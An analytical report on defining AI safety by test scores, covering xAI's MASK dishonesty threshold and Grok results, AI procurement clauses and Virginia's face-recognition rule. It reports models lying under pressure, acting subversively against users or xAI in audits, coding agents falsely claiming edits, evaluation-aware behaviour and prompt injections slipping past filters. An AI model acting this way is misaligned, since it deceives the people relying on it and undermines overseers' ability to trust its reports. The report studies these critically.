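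xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives the formula. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and also explicitly contradicts it. An evasive answer is therefore not a lie, and neither is any answer to a question on which the model has no stable belief. A model that lied on 430 of 1,000 questions would have a rate of 43 percent. If it had stable beliefs on only 800 of them, it lied on about 54 percent of the questions where MASK could have caught it.

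There is a reasonable argument for including such a test under loss of control, because people who supervise an AI system rely partly on its own account of what it has done, and a model that misreports under pressure is harder to supervise. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems*, which presents the test and reports results for 30 models, describes the test more modestly, as a check on whether a model will knowingly contradict its beliefs in settings where honesty matters, such as professional communication or statistical reporting. It calls the test only a first step.

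But the pressure in MASK comes from the prompt, so a model may score high for dishonesty partly because it is obedient. The painkiller model lied because its operator wanted it to, and it might also shut down promptly if the operator wanted that. A model with plans of its own could be truthful about liver damage and keep quiet about those plans. If a model told the same lie in the neutral conversation as in the pressured one, MASK would count it as honest. MASK also doesn't test whether a model would copy itself to other servers or prevent its own shutdown, the scenarios xAI's framework mentions when discussing loss of control.

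The main published criticism, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, appeared on the forum LessWrong and then the newsletter AI Lab Watch in 2025. It argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI system pursuing harmful goals of its own on a disastrous scale. That may be slightly overstated, since deceiving supervisors would help such a system avoid correction. But the criticism is right that xAI can't infer from a MASK score below 50 percent that the risk of losing control is acceptable, because the test doesn't measure most of what makes up that risk.

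The essay also calls the 50 percent threshold "comically bad". A model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and pass. The questions are meant to tempt a model into lying, so the result doesn't estimate how often it would lie to ordinary users. But xAI did not explain why half was acceptable. The company doesn't seem to have chosen the figure to fit Grok 4, since it had already used 50 percent as its example in February.

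xAI gave some reasons for its general approach. xAI called loss-of-control scenarios speculative and hard to specify, and described sound, realistic evaluations as difficult for the whole industry to build, partly because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. The company said it was working on more natural test environments. It also pointed to Grok's public conversations on the social network X, where it can watch for problems and respond quickly, and reported that its models did not show high levels of worrying tendencies in real use. It gave no figures for that claim. The point about realism is correct, but it counts against relying on a pass mark, because a model that behaves better when it notices a test will also pass more easily.

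### Scores near the threshold

xAI's model cards report these dishonesty rates:

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% | "Modified" MASK |
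| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |

Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, was well over the limit six days after the date on the framework. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but does not mention the limit. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every query that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. The company was not seriously concerned about the result because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model knew less about weapons and hacking than Grok 4.

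These are arguments for an exception, and xAI could have claimed one under a passage in the framework, but the card does not refer to that passage. The threshold applied to "system deployment" and had no exemption for coding models. According to the card, customers could also use the model for general chat, which is why xAI ran the tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* questions how an analysis of loss of control could leave out agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself. The omission is hard to justify, because a false report from a model that can change a company's software can do a supervisor more harm than one from a model that can only talk.

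The next model exceeded the limit in one of its two modes. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the model lied on 47 percent of questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63 percent when it did not. Adding an instruction to answer truthfully cut the rates to 21 and 54 percent, so the non-reasoning mode would have exceeded the limit even with the instruction. The card is inconsistent about whether customers got the model with such an instruction. One passage reports that xAI had implemented an honesty instruction, but another reports that the deployed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) did not include one. Grok 4 had scored 43 percent with such an instruction. The short instruction lowered the reasoning mode's score by 26 percentage points, yet xAI's threshold didn't specify which prompt or mode counted.

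Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point in its reasoning mode. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing the model's lies, but the company published no score for the model without that training. The model's lie rate was also higher than Grok 4's in both modes.

By April 2026 the rate had fallen to 27 percent. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says the improvement over Grok 4 is "possibly" due to better instruction-following. The test was a modified version of MASK, and the card does not describe the modifications. It gives Grok 4 the same 43 percent as in August 2025, so the comparison may mix two versions of the test. xAI also offered Grok 4.20 in a mode where several agents work together. This mode has no score because MASK has to replace the system prompt, which interferes with the agents' instructions. The December framework was still in force, so xAI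 released a multi-agent system without a published result on its only numerical test for loss of control.

The same card has evidence that bears more directly on loss of control. In an automated audit, an AI system put Grok in detailed scenarios designed to bring out particular kinds of misbehaviour. Grok 4.20 acted subversively against its user in 14 percent of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4 percent, compared with 23 and 12 percent for Grok 4. Some of this behaviour was a response to extreme provocation, such as evidence that the operator was intentionally flooding a village. xAI set no threshold for any of these results.

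The other pass mark, fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, is harder to trace through the model cards. For Grok 4.1, xAI reported how often restricted requests got past its input filter, a separate model that screens users' requests. The filter missed 3 percent of biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When the requests included a prompt injection, text written to trick the system, it missed 20 percent of biology requests and 12 percent of chemistry requests. The model may still have refused some of the requests that the filter missed, so the share it answered may be lower. The framework did not specify whether requests with prompt injections counted. For Grok 4.20, xAI wrote that the filter refused almost all direct requests, but gave no rate.

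In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI also corrected a mistake it had discovered in earlier cards. Its wider refusal test contains harmful requests in six languages, but those cards had reported results only for the English ones. Nobody outside the company could have noticed, because the test is internal.

### The rectified score

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent on "MASK-Rectified". If the test still has about 1,000 questions, that means roughly seven lies, where Grok 4 told about 430. A footnote explains the correction: the new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role, and knows it, instead of asserting a real belief.

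The idea behind this is sound, because a benchmark that treated fiction as lying would overstate dishonesty. But MASK often creates pressure by giving the model a role, as with the painkiller spokesman. The model is only playing a spokesman, but a customer who reads its answer may still take an overdose. Whether that answer counts as a lie under the new grading depends on what "obviously" playing a role means, and the card has no further explanation or examples.

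The rectified rate is therefore not comparable with the earlier ones. xAI published no score for Grok 4.5 under the old grading or for Grok 4 under the new one, so nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27 percent came from a more honest model and how much from a more lenient grader. Either score would largely answer that question. xAI had also dropped the threshold by then. It describes the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", consistent with the framework that took effect two weeks earlier.

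The same card includes a less flattering result from FalseClaimBench, an internal xAI benchmark that checks whether a coding agent claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84 percent of the time, compared with 59 and 38 percent for two competitors. Some of the remaining 16 percent may be mistakes rather than lies. Still, a supervisor would probably learn more from this result than from the 0.67 percent figure, though xAI lists it under coding abilities.

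### Ceilings and verbal thresholds

Other developers have used benchmark scores to decide when more thorough testing is required. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set a threshold of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, in its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024). If a model scored higher, Magic had to put a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, with matching safeguards, in place before developing the model much further or releasing it. Models below the threshold were exempt from this requirement. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, offers developers a template with the same kind of exemption.

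As with Test U, a low score shows only that a model is probably too weak to need closer study. This claim is smaller and easier to defend than the one xAI based on MASK, because a model that is poor at everything is unlikely to be good at designing weapons. But the exemption is sound only if models that score low on the benchmark also pose little danger, and a specialised virology model could be dangerous yet do badly at programming contests. LiveCodeBench also keeps adding new problems, so a score of 50 percent may be easier or harder to reach on one edition than on the next.

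Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their main thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. Test scores indicate that a model may have reached a level. An internal advisory group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

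No benchmark alone can show whether a model has crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under such safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had. A fixed cutoff score would probably not have led to that decision. A developer using judgement can account for a test that has become too easy or a danger that no test covers, and can err on the side of caution when the evidence is unclear.

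It can also err the other way, and outsiders would find that hard to detect. They could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed xAI's test by comparing its score with the threshold, and a critic pointed this out soon afterwards. Under xAI's current framework, the company could sell the same model after an "overall judgment" that its risks were acceptable, and outsiders would have no published figure to check that decision against. The MASK threshold was a poor measure of loss of control, but it let outsiders see that xAI had broken a commitment.

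### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so much of what the criteria call for was missing from every framework.

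One of the most common gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of a given harm that a company will accept. An example would be a less than one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. xAI's threshold of "less than 1 in 2 on MASK" is instead a limit on a test score, which has no known relation to anyone's chance of being hurt. The researchers also found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

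The percentages depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted and graded them, so a framework that scored 36 percent is not necessarily twice as safe as one that scored 18. The benchmark industries, aviation and nuclear power, also have an advantage because they can base their risk estimates on decades of accident records. Some of the results are already out of date, as xAI alone has replaced its framework twice since the assessed versions appeared. The grades cover only what companies wrote, so a company that published a strict threshold would keep its grade even if it released a model that failed it.

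## What do AI contracts say about tests and safety?

A company can drop a pass mark it set for itself, as xAI did, but a pass mark in a contract binds the supplier until the buyer agrees to change it. If the supplier misses it, the buyer can claim money or end the contract. Public examples of contracts with a pass mark for safety are hard to find. The United States government now claims the right to run safety tests on the language models it buys, but its contract terms don't appear to name a test or a score. The figures in AI contracts and insurance policies mostly concern accuracy and other kinds of performance.

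### Where a test can enter a contract

The buyer of the invented assistant could put Test T in six different places.

| Place | Illustrative term | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "The assistant shall score at least 90 percent on Test T." | The supplier has not delivered what it promised and owes a correction or damages |
| Acceptance test | "The buyer shall pay once the assistant has scored 90 percent in a trial at the buyer's offices." | The buyer can reject the assistant and keep its money |
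| Warranty | "The assistant will score at least 90 percent for twelve months after delivery." | The supplier must repair the assistant or pay damages |
| Service level | "The supplier shall run Test T every month and report the score." | The buyer gets a discount on that month's fee |
| Ground for termination | "The buyer may terminate after two consecutive scores below 85 percent." | The buyer can leave without penalty |
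| Insurance trigger | "The insurer shall pay for losses if the score falls below 85 percent." | The insurer pays, up to the policy's limit |

An acceptance test protects the buyer only at delivery. Suppliers of AI services often replace the model behind a product without renaming it, so an assistant that passed in January may be a different system in March. By then the buyer has paid, and can object only if the contract includes a warranty, a service-level commitment or a right to terminate.

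The contract also has to settle who runs the test and exactly what system is tested. A supplier can run the test cheaply but has an interest in the result, and could run Test T ten times and report only the best score. A buyer may lack the skill, and an outside tester needs access to the system and has to be paid. Settings also affect scores, as Grok 4 Fast's results showed, so a term that requires "the assistant" to reach 90 percent should specify the model version, its standing instructions and the tools it can use.

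An IEEE procurement standard, P3119, can help public bodies buy AI systems. Two leaders of its working group described the draft in IEEE Spectrum in 2024. Under the draft, an agency first defines its problem and how much risk it will tolerate. It then scores the vendor and the product, negotiates terms, and monitors risks and performance after signing. The working group found that buyers often skip the first step. A buyer who has not decided how much risk is tolerable has no good reason to choose a pass mark of 90 percent over 80 or 99.

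### The American draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs procurement for much of the US federal government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft clause for AI contracts, released in March 2026. The draft let the government run automated assessments at any time "using its own benchmarks". These could cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The draft used the word "safety" twice but did not define it.

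Under the draft, the government would assess the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the contractor had to supply the interfaces for automated assessment. This was a good choice of what to test, because a supplier could not satisfy the clause with a good score from a version prepared specially for testing.

The draft did not require the government to disclose its benchmarks. It classed them, along with every prompt that officials typed, as "Government Data". It barred contractors from training models on this data and allowed their staff to look at it only where strictly necessary. Although test questions would pass through the contractor's computers on every run, these terms would in effect create a held-out test, one whose questions the tester keeps from developers so that they cannot train systems on them.

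Two more terms dealt with changes to the model. Before replacing a model, the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. An agency could then have run the same benchmark on both. The contractor also had to report, within seven days of identifying it, any change that materially weakened "safety guardrails" or increased bias, though it might never identify such a change if it didn't test its updates.

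If a system did badly, the government could suspend it until the contractor had "satisfactorily addressed" the problem, but the draft gave no measure for deding this. The draft was more specific about bias. Its "Unbiased AI Principles" required a system to be truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", and the contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to follow them. If the government terminated the contract for cause because the contractor had not complied with these principles, the contractor owed reasonable decommissioning costs, but the draft imposed no such costs for failing a safety test.

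The draft also restricted refusals, one of the most common ways of making a model safe. Under its licence terms, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A refusal that counts as harmless on Test T could therefore be a breach under the draft. A contractor facing a government safety benchmark would have had to guess which refusals the government wanted. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* linked another licence term, which allowed "any lawful Government purpose", to a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

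According to the same article, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department division that assesses new AI models, agreed to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. GSA's spokesman did not respond when FedScoop asked what the scoring rubric would look like and whether the agency would publish the assessments.

### What survived in the final clause

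GSA's second draft, published in June, kept the government's right to test without warning, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The government would have to disclose its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as its reason for acting against a contractor.

The software industry objected to the secrecy. The Business Software Alliance (2026) asked the government to use widely available evaluation methods, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) warned that undisclosed methods left contractors open to arbitrary termination. As with the classified cyber benchmark, there is a better case for hiding the questions than for hiding the scoring rule. If the government published the rule, suppliers would know what it meant by "safety" and could check the decision against the rule if they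 lost a contract over it.

The agency issued the final clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's acquisition rules that serves as policy until formal rulemaking. Its new title refers to safeguarding data within large language models, but the clause still gives the government the right to test for safety.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
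|---|---|---|
| What the government may test for | Bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors it chooses | The same list |
| Systems covered | AI systems in general | Language models that are a material feature of the purchase and receive or produce government data |
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accurate, objective answers |
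| Suspension | Until the contractor has dealt with performance issues | "At any time" |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, after termination for breach of the principles | No more than 25 percent of the affected order, after termination for cause |
| Weaker guardrails | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Named test or passing score | None | None reported |

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the terms on testing, suspension and notice. Tests are less important as a legal trigger in the final suspension clause than in the March draft. Under the draft, a contractor could hope to end a suspension by fixing the fault and doing better on a retest. The final clause lets the government suspend a model without citing a test score, and a good score gives the contractor no right to resume.

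Termination for cause, which has financial consequences, requires a breach of contract. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that a single duty of reasonable efforts replaces all the Unbiased AI Principles. A contractor whose model scored low for truthfulness could reply that it had trained and checked the model sensibly and that the model made mistakes anyway. The score would be evidence about the contractor's efforts, but a judge would still have to decide how much effort was reasonable, as in the dispute over Falstaff's beer. The contractor's position seems even stronger on safety, since the reported duty covers only factual accuracy and objectivity.

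The clause overrides the supplier's own commercial terms where the two conflict, so a supplier could not use a definition of "safe" in its standard contract to escape a government assessment. Contractors are also responsible for models they do not control, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. A firm that builds a benefits chatbot on another company's model could be held responsible for an update it did not make and heard about late. If the other company retires the model, the firm must notify the government within five business days of learning this and make best efforts to provide access to the successor.

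FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* reports that the final clause no longer lists the Unbiased AI Principles but still lets the government ask for testing methods tied to them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, pointed out that an executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles, which limited what GSA could do. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She wanted requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public could understand. The meaning of "safety" in the clause is also unclear, but the term attracts less suspicion because people generally support safety.

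### The Pentagon's specification for a benchmark

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has been more explicit about what makes a test good. In March 2026, together with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, it asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that connects to AI models, runs tests on them and reports the results. The project is called Mystic Depot. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), companies also had to propose methods for writing benchmarks that would:

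- start from a particular mission, identify the capabilities it needs and divide them into measurable tasks in realistic scenarios;
- have clear scoring criteria and distinguish between levels of performance;
- be valid and reliable;
- use open models to set a fair baseline;
- resist gaming, and adapt as requirements and models change;
- cover unclassified, secret and top secret work.

The request for validity is important because it requires somebody to show that a score means what the buyer thinks it means. GSA's March draft put no such condition on the government's own benchmarks. Adaptability makes scores from different editions hard to compare, as with LiveCodeBench, but the open models can help. If a supplier's score falls from one edition to the next, the government can run the same open model on both editions and see whether its score falls too.

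These benchmarks are mainly meant to measure how well a system does a job. The Pentagon also wants to know whether people and machines working together do better than either alone. The harness has to support adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a system fail, so it could uncover dangers too. But none of the reported requirements sets a passing score or defines "safe". A model could be excellent at analysing satellite images and still be easy for an enemy to manipulate.

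### Europe's annexes

The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI leave the figures for the parties to set. A group of procurement specialists working with the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. They come in a full version for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter version for other systems. The clauses are voluntary, but they were one model for the contract language in the IEEE standard.

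The full version turns the AI Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier promises to manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In an annex, the parties specify the accuracy levels and how they will be measured. A hospital buying software to read brain scans might require it to miss no more than 2 percent of strokes in a set of 5,000 past scans. That would be a threshold on a named evaluation. Accuracy is a large part of safety for such software, but the test would not measure whether tired doctors trust the software too much.

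The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. If the software misses 3 percent of strokes, the terms of that contract determine whether the hospital can reject it, pay less or claim damages. A buyer that leaves the annex vague has only the general promise of suitable accuracy, and a court would have to decide what level of accuracy was suitable.

### Insurance against a bad score

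Insurers have to decide in advance which events they will pay for, so they have good reason to define those events with numbers. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured AI performance since 2018 under the name aiSure. Typically, an AI developer guarantees its customer a level of performance. Munich Re examines the system, sets a premium, and covers the developer's payments to the customer if the system falls short.

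As a made-up example, suppose a developer guarantees that its filter will stop 95 percent of fraudulent payments by value. Criminals attempt $10 million of fraud in a year, and the filter stops 92 percent. The customer loses $800,000 instead of the $500,000 it had accepted, and the policy pays the $300,000 difference. The guarantee is based on losses from real payments, so it is much closer to what the buyer cares about than a score on Test T.

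It works because fraud is common and shows up in the accounts. But if an assistant has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster, the insurer could watch it for a decade without seeing one. Munich Re negotiates its policies privately, so the thresholds customers have agreed to are not public.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, comes closer to insuring safety. It combines certification with insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, has sections on safety, security, reliability and data. Independent testers try to provoke harmful output and other failures at least every three months, so a certificate partly reflects the current version of the agent. The standard is public, but the individual policies are not, and they determine how a bad test result affects a customer's cover.

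None of these public documents defines "safe" as a particular score on a named test. The closest are the American clause, which mentions safety but leaves the test and the score to the government, and the stroke example and the fraud policy, which set thresholds for performance rather than safety. These documents are weak evidence about private contracts, most of which are confidential. A bank and its AI supplier may well have signed something like the invented clause about Test T. Still, there are reasons to expect few such clauses. A supplier would be promising a result it can't fully control, and a buyer might be unable to argue that a system with a passing score was still unsafe, depending on how a court read the definition.

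### How Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI

The best-known threshold in an AI contract concerns intelligence rather than safety. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, except for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI describes AGI roughly as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The exception meant that OpenAI stood to gain by announcing AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain by denying it for as long as possible.

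The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors were entitled. Profits are easier to verify than general intelligence, but they also depend on prices, costs and competitors. OpenAI could earn $100 billion from a chatbot that few people would call AGI, or lose money on a system that everyone would call AGI. The reported test also requires judgement, because someone has to forecast whether the systems are capable of generating the profits.

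In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a different solution, in which a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A panel can look at everything a system does, including abilities that nobody foresaw when the parties signed. But the parties cannot predict its decision, and their public summary did not name the panel's members or give its criteria. Large sums depended on the decision, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

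Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs through 2032. Fixed dates work here because the terms had used AGI mainly to decide when rights and payments would end. The buyer of a safe assistant cannot replace a safety requirement with a date, because safety is part of what it is paying for.

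## Are test-based definitions read narrowly or broadly?

Suppose the supplier in the invented contract delivers an assistant that can make payments and scores 93 percent on Test T. A fraudster e-mails it a false invoice, and it sends him $40,000 of the buyer's money. Test T scores only written answers, so the payment doesn't affect the result. The buyer sues, and a judge has to decide what the supplier promised. In the contract, the supplier agrees to deliver "a safe assistant", and the next sentence says that an assistant "is safe if" at least 90 percent of its answers pass.

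On the narrow reading, the assistant only has to pass the named evaluation. Because the definition replaces the ordinary meaning of "safe" and the assistant passed, the supplier owes nothing under this clause. On the broad reading, the assistant must also have the target property. "Safe" keeps its ordinary meaning and the 90 percent is a minimum, so an assistant that pays strangers on request isn't safe, whatever its score.

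The grammar favours the supplier, because "safe if" makes the score enough, whereas "safe only if" would make it necessary and leave the buyer free to argue that the system also had to meet other conditions. But people often write "if" when they mean "only if", so a judge may look through the rest of the contract for signs of what the parties meant. If another clause obliges the supplier to correct "any unsafe behaviour" after delivery, for example, the parties probably did not think that a pass was enough to make the system safe.

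### The case for each reading

The supplier's best argument is that it had no notice of any other requirement. It can run Test T and work out what compliance will cost, but it can't work out that cost if a judge may later add wrongful payments to the list of harms. The narrow reading also makes disputes predictable, since any two judges will agree that 93 is more than 90. The broad reading brings back the expense that the parties named a test to avoid. The buyer also agreed to the wording, and could have asked for a test of payments, though it might have had to pay more for an assistant that passed one.

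American judges often read statutes this way. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an employee claimed that his company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to his managers. In ordinary English he was a whistleblower, but the statute defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The US Supreme Court applied the statute's definition and ruled against him.

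The buyer can reply that nobody wants an assistant for its score on Test T. The clause was meant to keep the buyer out of trouble, and a reading that ignores the $40,000 loss defeats that purpose. The supplier also chose to sell a "safe" assistant rather than a "Test T-compliant" one, so it benefited from what readers expect of the word. Finally, the narrow reading rewards suppliers for gaming the test. The buyer can therefore use Scott and Triantis's argument for drafting vague terms to argue for reading a precise term broadly.

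Courts sometimes let the ordinary meaning of a word limit its definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn. Prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the chemical weapons treaty. That law defines a chemical weapon to include almost any harmful chemical. The Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because people wouldn't ordinarily call what she used a chemical weapon. The Court mainly wanted to keep federal law out of local crime, so the case gives only modest support to a buyer who argues that the ordinary meaning of "safe" should limit a contract's definition of it.

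The strength of these arguments depends on who is relying on the text and what happens to the loser. Two companies with lawyers could have agreed on a different definition, which favours the narrow reading. That reason doesn't apply to a hospital patient who sees the word "safe" on a screen and had no say in the definition. Notice matters most where breaking the rule can lead to a fine or a prison sentence, because it is harsh to punish someone who met the published number. The supplier usually knows better than the buyer what Test T leaves out, which is a reason to make the supplier bear the loss, unless the buyer switched on the payment function without telling the supplier.

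### Virginia's 98 percent rule

Virginia's law on police face recognition shows how much room for argument remains when a legislature names both a test and a score. The rule applied from 2022 until it expired on 1 July 2026. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the state's purchasing division could approve software only if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had evaluated it in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. The software's algorithm, the part that compares faces, also had to meet two conditions:

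- It had to reach at least 98 percent true positives on one or more datasets "relevant to the application".
- It had to show "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

A true positive is a correct match between two photos of the same person. The most important of the law's other safeguards barred police from using a match to establish probable cause for a search or arrest warrant.

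#### One face or many

Face recognition software can do one-to-one or one-to-many matching. NIST explains that one-to-one matching confirms that two photos show the same person, for instance to unlock a phone or check a passport. One-to-many matching searches a database for a person's face, which is what investigators need when they have a picture of an unknown suspect. Virginia's state police had a system for comparing an unknown face with mug shots, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

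Under the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), issued in June, an algorithm qualified with 98 percent true positives on either at least five one-to-one datasets or three one-to-many datasets. The state therefore asked for more datasets than the law did, but allowed all of them to come from one-to-one matching, which investigators seldom perform.

The difference matters because every extra face in the database is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a formula for software that carries out a search as a series of one-to-one comparisons. If the false match rate for a single comparison is FMR and the database holds N people, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is

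1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Take a false match rate of one in 100,000, which sounds very low:

| People in the database | Chance of at least one false match per search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 percent |
| 10,000 | About 10 percent |
| 100,000 | About 63 percent |
| 1,600,000 | Almost 100 percent, with about 16 false matches expected |

The database in the last row is the size of an FBI mug shot collection that NIST used in a 2019 study. Police can reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but then the software misses more of the people they are looking for. The formula doesn't fit all software. NIST found that most search algorithms work this way, but a significant minority do not, and some of those keep the rate of false matches steady as the database grows.

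Since most search algorithms use one-to-one comparisons, the state could argue that one-to-one results are relevant to searches. But NIST's formula carries false match rates over to searches, and the law set its threshold for true positives. A true positive rate of 98 percent means the software fails to recognise the right person 2 percent of the time. It doesn't limit how often the software picks the wrong person, since software that declared every pair of faces a match would score 100 percent.

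NIST prevents that trick in its one-to-one tests by setting each algorithm's cutoff to produce a fixed rate of false matches. The one-to-many results in the directive have no such protection. The heading of the directive's list of approved algorithms includes the code "R=1, T=0", which in NIST's notation means that the right person came first in the list of candidates and the software applied no minimum level of resemblance. Without a minimum, the software will offer a candidate even if the person in the picture isn't in the database.

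The law's opponents worried about false matches. In the 2022 debate, the Virginia delegate Cia Price cited Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested for shoplifting after software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to grainy footage from a watch shop. According to Price, when Williams denied the theft, an officer replied, "Well, the computer said you did." A requirement of 98 percent true positives does not address false matches.

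NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes one measure of missed matches that compares medium-quality airport immigration photos with high-quality portraits. Accuracy can fall sharply when the photo comes from a surveillance camera, so a score on airport photos may also be a poor guide to accuracy in a search like the one in Detroit.

On a narrow reading of "relevant to the application", any NIST dataset of faces qualifies, because the application is face recognition. On a broad reading, the data must resemble what the police do with the software. The law's wording favours the broad reading, because it defined face recognition as comparing faces "for the purpose of identification", and NIST uses "identification" for one-to-many searches and "verification" for one-to-one checks. The state's best reply is that some of the law's fourteen authorized uses, such as identifying a person in custody, could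 involve comparing two photos. That would justify approving an algorithm for those uses but not for searches of mug shots, a distinction the directive didn't make.

#### How much variation is minimal?

The law gave no figure for "minimal performance variations", and neither did the directive. NIST's tables offer several ways of summarising the differences between groups, including the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's and the ratio of the worst rate to the average. They can rank the same algorithms differently. Consider two invented ones:

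| | Missed matches, best group | Missed matches, worst group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.1 percent | 0.4 percent | 4 | 0.3 points |
| Algorithm B | 1.0 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.8 | 0.8 points |

A treats groups less equally than B when measured by the ratio, but more equally when measured by the difference. B is also worse for everyone. Both would pass the 98 percent threshold, and an official could lawfully have rejected either one, or neither.

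It was also unclear which errors counted. NIST reports missed matches and false matches separately, and they have different causes. Missed matches often come from poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin, while false matches vary between groups even when the pictures are good. In searches, false matches are the greater danger to innocent people. NIST's 2019 study found higher false match rates for African American women in one-to-many matching, though not with every algorithm, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face*). The categories in Virginia's law also didn't quite match NIST's. NIST's summary tables compare people by region of birth, age and sex, while the law referred to race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

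Readers could easily think the law was stricter than it was. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, describes the requirement as 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups", but those words were not in the enacted text. An algorithm that recognised 99 percent of white men and 97 percent of Black women might have met the law's requirement, if officials considered two points a minimal variation, but it would have failed the version in the training document.

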